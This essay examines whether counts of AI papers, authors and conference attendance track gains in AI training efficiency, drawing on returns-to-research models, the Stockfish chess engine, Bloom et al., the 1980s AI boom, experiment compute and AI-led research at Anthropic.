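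The Transformer built on earlier papers about attention, the method it uses to relate words to one another. Its gains also arrived gradually, because its lead grows with compute and developers took years to build larger models. Both points help defend paper counts, but they also make it harder to test whether the counts agree with efficiency measures. If one idea can produce gains for a decade, a smooth rise in efficiency is weak evidence of how many useful ideas researchers had in any given year.

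Most efficiency estimates also cannot show whether the two measures agree from year to year. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for image recognition and Ho and colleagues' formula for language models both assume that methods improve at the same rate every year, so a yearly series from either one would be smooth even if actual progress was uneven.

Chess has the best record of when efficiency gains actually occurred. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracks Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency mostly rose in small steps, but it jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Progress in neural networks may be just as uneven, and a count that gives every paper equal weight would not show this.

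### Returns to research

Economists use the returns to research to measure how results grow with effort. The returns are 2 if doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency, and 0.5 if doubling it raises efficiency by 41%.

When effort has grown by a steady percentage for a long time, the total of all past effort grows by the same percentage. The returns are then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both in logarithms. Suppose that efficiency improves 3× a year. If AI papers measure effort and grow 8.8% a year, the returns are

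ln(3) / ln(1.088) = 1.099 / 0.084 ≈ 13.

If papers instead double every two years, as in cs.AI, the denominator is 0.347 and the returns are about 3.2. Only the choice of paper count has changed. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the two paper counts give returns of 27 and 6.6.

Returns of 13 would mean that every doubling of the AI literature makes training about 8,000 times more efficient. By the same calculation, chip research, a famous case of rapid progress, has returns of a little over 4. AI research may be three times as productive by this measure, but it seems likelier that the effort behind better AI methods has grown much faster than the number of AI papers.

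Dividing growth rates is also a crude method. Erdil and colleagues use a fuller model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β),

where A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly progress slows as efficiency rises and the easy improvements run out. The returns to research are λ/β.

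The formula also shows why forecasters care whether the returns exceed 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research and every gain in efficiency lets a developer run proportionally more of them. Effort then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A depends on A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if returns exceed 1, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Stockfish gives the clearest comparison of the two methods. Erdil and colleagues counted a rise of about 99 points in its chess rating as a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out changes to the program. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. Fitting the full model to 255 data points gave returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

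One answer is above 1 and the other is below it, and they differ by almost a factor of three. Division works well when effort and efficiency are both growing steadily. But a young project with plenty of easy improvements left can advance quickly for years without much increase in effort, so division overstates how productive that effort is. The figures of 13 and 3.2 for AI papers come from division too, so they may also be too high.

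### Author counts in four fields

Erdil and colleagues came closest to testing counts of research activity against efficiency gains. They took published rates of improvement for four kinds of software and measured effort by the number of authors in OpenAlex who had published on each subject. Each field had only one data point, its average rate of improvement over the whole period, so they combined it with broad starting assumptions about λ and β.

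The table shows their estimates. The growth in authors is worked backwards from their simple divisions.

| Field | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in authors per year | Returns to research (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 2.5× | 89% | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (samples needed) | 2015–2019 | 2.1× | 58% | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 1.4× | 9% | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
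| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1× | 8% | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The fields with faster growth in authors also improved faster, in the same order. This is probably the best evidence that counts of research activity and efficiency gains agree. But there are only four fields, measured over different periods, and faster progress may have attracted more authors. Erdil and colleagues warn about this in their chess results, since people may put more effort into areas that already look promising. After AlexNet's success in 2012, many researchers moved into deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) because it was working.

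How research input is defined also matters a great deal. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers OpenAlex labelled as both computer vision and deep learning. Few papers carried both labels in 2012, so the number of authors grew very quickly from a small base. With a count that grew as slowly as AI papers in general, simple division would have given returns of 11 instead of 1.45. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they had too little data to tell which measure of effort fits best.

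The SAT figure is the weakest because its rate of improvement was not directly measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware performance doubled every two years. The intervals in all four rows also depend on the model being right, which a single data point cannot confirm.

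According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, published estimates of the returns to research effort are uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's recent central estimate is 1.07. If the returns are about 1 and efficiency improves 3× a year, research effort must also have grown about 3× a year. Growth in AI papers of 8.8% a year is much slower than that, and so is a doubling every two years. Either the returns are much higher than most researchers think, or most of the growth in effort doesn't appear in the paper count.

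Ho raises a third possibility, that analysts have been crediting research effort with gains that came from bigger training runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, all the changes except the two scale-dependent ones add up to a gain of only 2.6×, almost the same as the growth in yearly AI papers. Dividing the gain by the growth in papers gives returns of about 1. The close match is partly luck, and the calculation understates researchers' contribution because it leaves out the two most valuable ideas. But a forecaster can get returns of 1 or 13 from much the same evidence, depending on what they count as a result of research.

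### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) is the best-known attempt to compare research effort with results. For most industries, it measures effort by dividing research spending by a typical researcher's wage, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

In farming, research on breeding and engineering better corn and soybeans grew more than 20-fold, while a broader measure that added research on pesticides and fertilisers grew only 6-fold. Yields of the two crops did not grow any faster as research increased. For cotton and wheat, though, there were long periods when steady research produced steady growth in yields.

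Bloom and colleagues' medical example is the most relevant to AI papers because it uses publications to measure research effort. Spending on each disease was hard to work out, so they counted journal articles and clinical trials and compared them with the years of life saved. The years saved per article sometimes held steady or rose, mostly before 1990, but fell in the long run. Douglas and Verstyuk instead treat papers as a product of research, alongside patents and benchmark scores. Both approaches are valid, but an analyst who switches between them can't estimate returns to research.

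Clancy also describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which applied the same approach to machine learning. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic in arXiv and Web of Science, a database of scholarly papers. He measured progress with standard benchmarks, including 56 for computer vision. The number of computer vision authors grew about tenfold without a visible increase in the rate of progress. He found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items).

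Besiroglu's results suggest that each extra author added less than the one before. But benchmark accuracy cannot go above 100%, so later gains tend to look small even when they are hard to achieve. The scores also include the effect of larger training runs, which makes researchers look more productive than they were. These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. Because he did not divide out compute, his thesis doesn't test author counts against efficiency.

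One objection to all of this work is that researchers may have been pursuing goals other than the one being measured. Crop scientists, for example, also try to make plants resist drought and pests, which may not raise yields in a normal year. Clancy accepts the point but doubts that it is large enough to explain the corn figures, because the share of research aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83% to 95%. The objection is stronger for AI, since many AI papers apply existing methods to medicine or robotics and were never meant to make training more efficient.

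Another objection is that constant effort may produce constant additions instead of constant percentage growth. Clancy imagines cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their collection grows 10% a year when it has ten recipes and 1% when it has a hundred, even though inventing a recipe has not become harder. He answers that economic models already allow for this, because researchers' tools improve as the economy grows, and that people care about the percentage rate anyway. Measured AI efficiency has so far kept multiplying, so this objection matters less for AI.

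The statistical problem is more serious. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy, the number of researchers and productivity both rise steadily, with a correlation of 0.97. Erdil and colleagues point out that this makes 67 years of data about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder. When they refitted the data, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They conclude only that the data alone can't show that researchers matter.

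Any two series that grow by roughly constant percentages will have a correlation close to 1, even if they are as unrelated as AI papers and house prices. A high correlation between paper counts and training efficiency would therefore be weak evidence that paper counts track progress.

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on a discussion forum, covers 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 well-cited arXiv papers. The average number of authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023, and its author interprets this as a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers must learn more before they can add anything new. A commenter replied that publishing habits could explain both trends, for example if students need more papers and get them by collaborating. The post's author later called the finding a weak update to a belief he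 already held, and said he would like to see the growth in researchers compared with the growth in papers, which neither he nor the commenter had done.

Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) gives another reason not to expect papers and gains to match closely. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem. The sorting family has 25 algorithms, including merge sort and bubble sort, according to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, apparently an earlier draft. Half of the families barely improved, while 14% improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families improved at least as much as hardware did.

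These are exact algorithms, which always find the right answer, so the percentages may not apply to neural networks. The survey also counted algorithm families rather than papers, so it can't show how much effort went into the families that didn't improve. But if progress is this uneven, a field's total number of papers will be a poor guide to how much any one of its methods has improved.

### A test from the 1980s

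AI has already been through one boom and bust, so we can compare conference attendance with the origins of methods that researchers still use. In the early 1980s companies began selling expert systems, programs that apply rules written with the help of human specialists. In the middle of the decade, several thousand people attended AAAI and IJCAI, the main general AI conferences, many of them to buy or sell products. The market for the specialised computers that ran expert systems collapsed in 1987, and attendance was much lower for most of the 1990s.

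Conference attendance did not track the development of the methods behind today's systems. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how much each parameter contributed to an error, became widely known through a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, although others had worked out the mathematics in the 1970s. Attendance was near its peak in 1986, but mostly because of interest in expert systems. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits, and Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the basis of DeepMind's Atari player. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, when public interest in AI was low.

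In hindsight, the 1990s look at least as productive for AI as the mid-1980s, although attendance suggested that progress was fastest in the mid-1980s and had slowed by the 1990s. Attendance tracked commercial excitement about a method that contributed little to modern neural networks.

This is a small test, and hindsight makes it easier to pass, because anyone choosing a few methods that later succeeded can find some that appeared in quiet years. It also provides no evidence about efficiency at the time, because nobody was measuring the compute needed to train a neural network to a fixed score. The gains from LeCun's and Hochreiter's work came mostly after chips became fast enough to use it. If an idea can take 20 years to produce benefits, even an accurate count of good ideas would be a poor measure of current efficiency.

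Douglas and Verstyuk say that the "AI winters", which they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, don't stand out as exceptions in their model. But they have only one data point per decade before 2000, so most of a six-year slump could fall between two points. Their data can show that AI research kept growing over the long run, but not whether papers or results dipped when conference attendance fell.

### Experiments that leave no author

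Counts of papers, authors and attendees leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If so, finding out which ideas work takes large test runs as well as people, and a laboratory that doubles its compute may learn more without hiring anyone.

Erdil and colleagues found a statistically clear link between effort and progress only for the chess engine Stockfish (p = 0.004), where they measured effort by the number of tests developers ran. A plausible reason is that tests are closer to the work that produces gains, but the evidence is modest, and the Stockfish data also vary more than the data for the whole economy.

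Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 of the methods used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the methods that took substantial resources, the compute needed doubled every year. But about half of the 36 could still have been developed if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Experiment compute therefore seems important for some ideas and unnecessary for many others, so it can't simply replace the number of researchers as the measure of effort.

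Spending on compute has grown much faster than the number of papers. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, and companies rarely publish how much they spend on experiments.

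A rough calculation shows how much counting computing power as part of research effort could lower the estimated returns. Douglas and Verstyuk's model gives people a weight of 0.8 and computing power a weight of 0.2, based on how much American research companies spend on wages. If the number of researchers grows 8.8% a year, like AI papers, and experiment compute quadruples every year, combined effort grows 41% a year. With efficiency tripling every year, the returns fall from 13, counting researchers alone, to 3.2. If people and compute have equal weights, which may be closer to the truth at the largest laboratories, effort doubles every year and the returns are 1.5.

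The calculated result is within the range of published estimates, so the missing compute could explain most of the disagreement between paper counts and efficiency measures. But the growth rate comes from one company's total spending and the weights are guesses, so the calculation isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

Research done by AI systems is a newer gap in the counts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They also measure who led the work rather than how useful the results were, so Claude's share of the progress may be much larger or smaller than 26%.

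If the 26% came on top of an unchanged amount of human work, Anthropic's total research effort grew by about a third in six months. If Claude instead took over tasks that people used to do, effort may hardly have grown. The number of authors and conference attendees could be the same in both cases. An economist who relied on those counts would see efficiency improve faster with no extra researchers and wrongly conclude that ideas had become easier to find, because the counts leave out the work Claude added.
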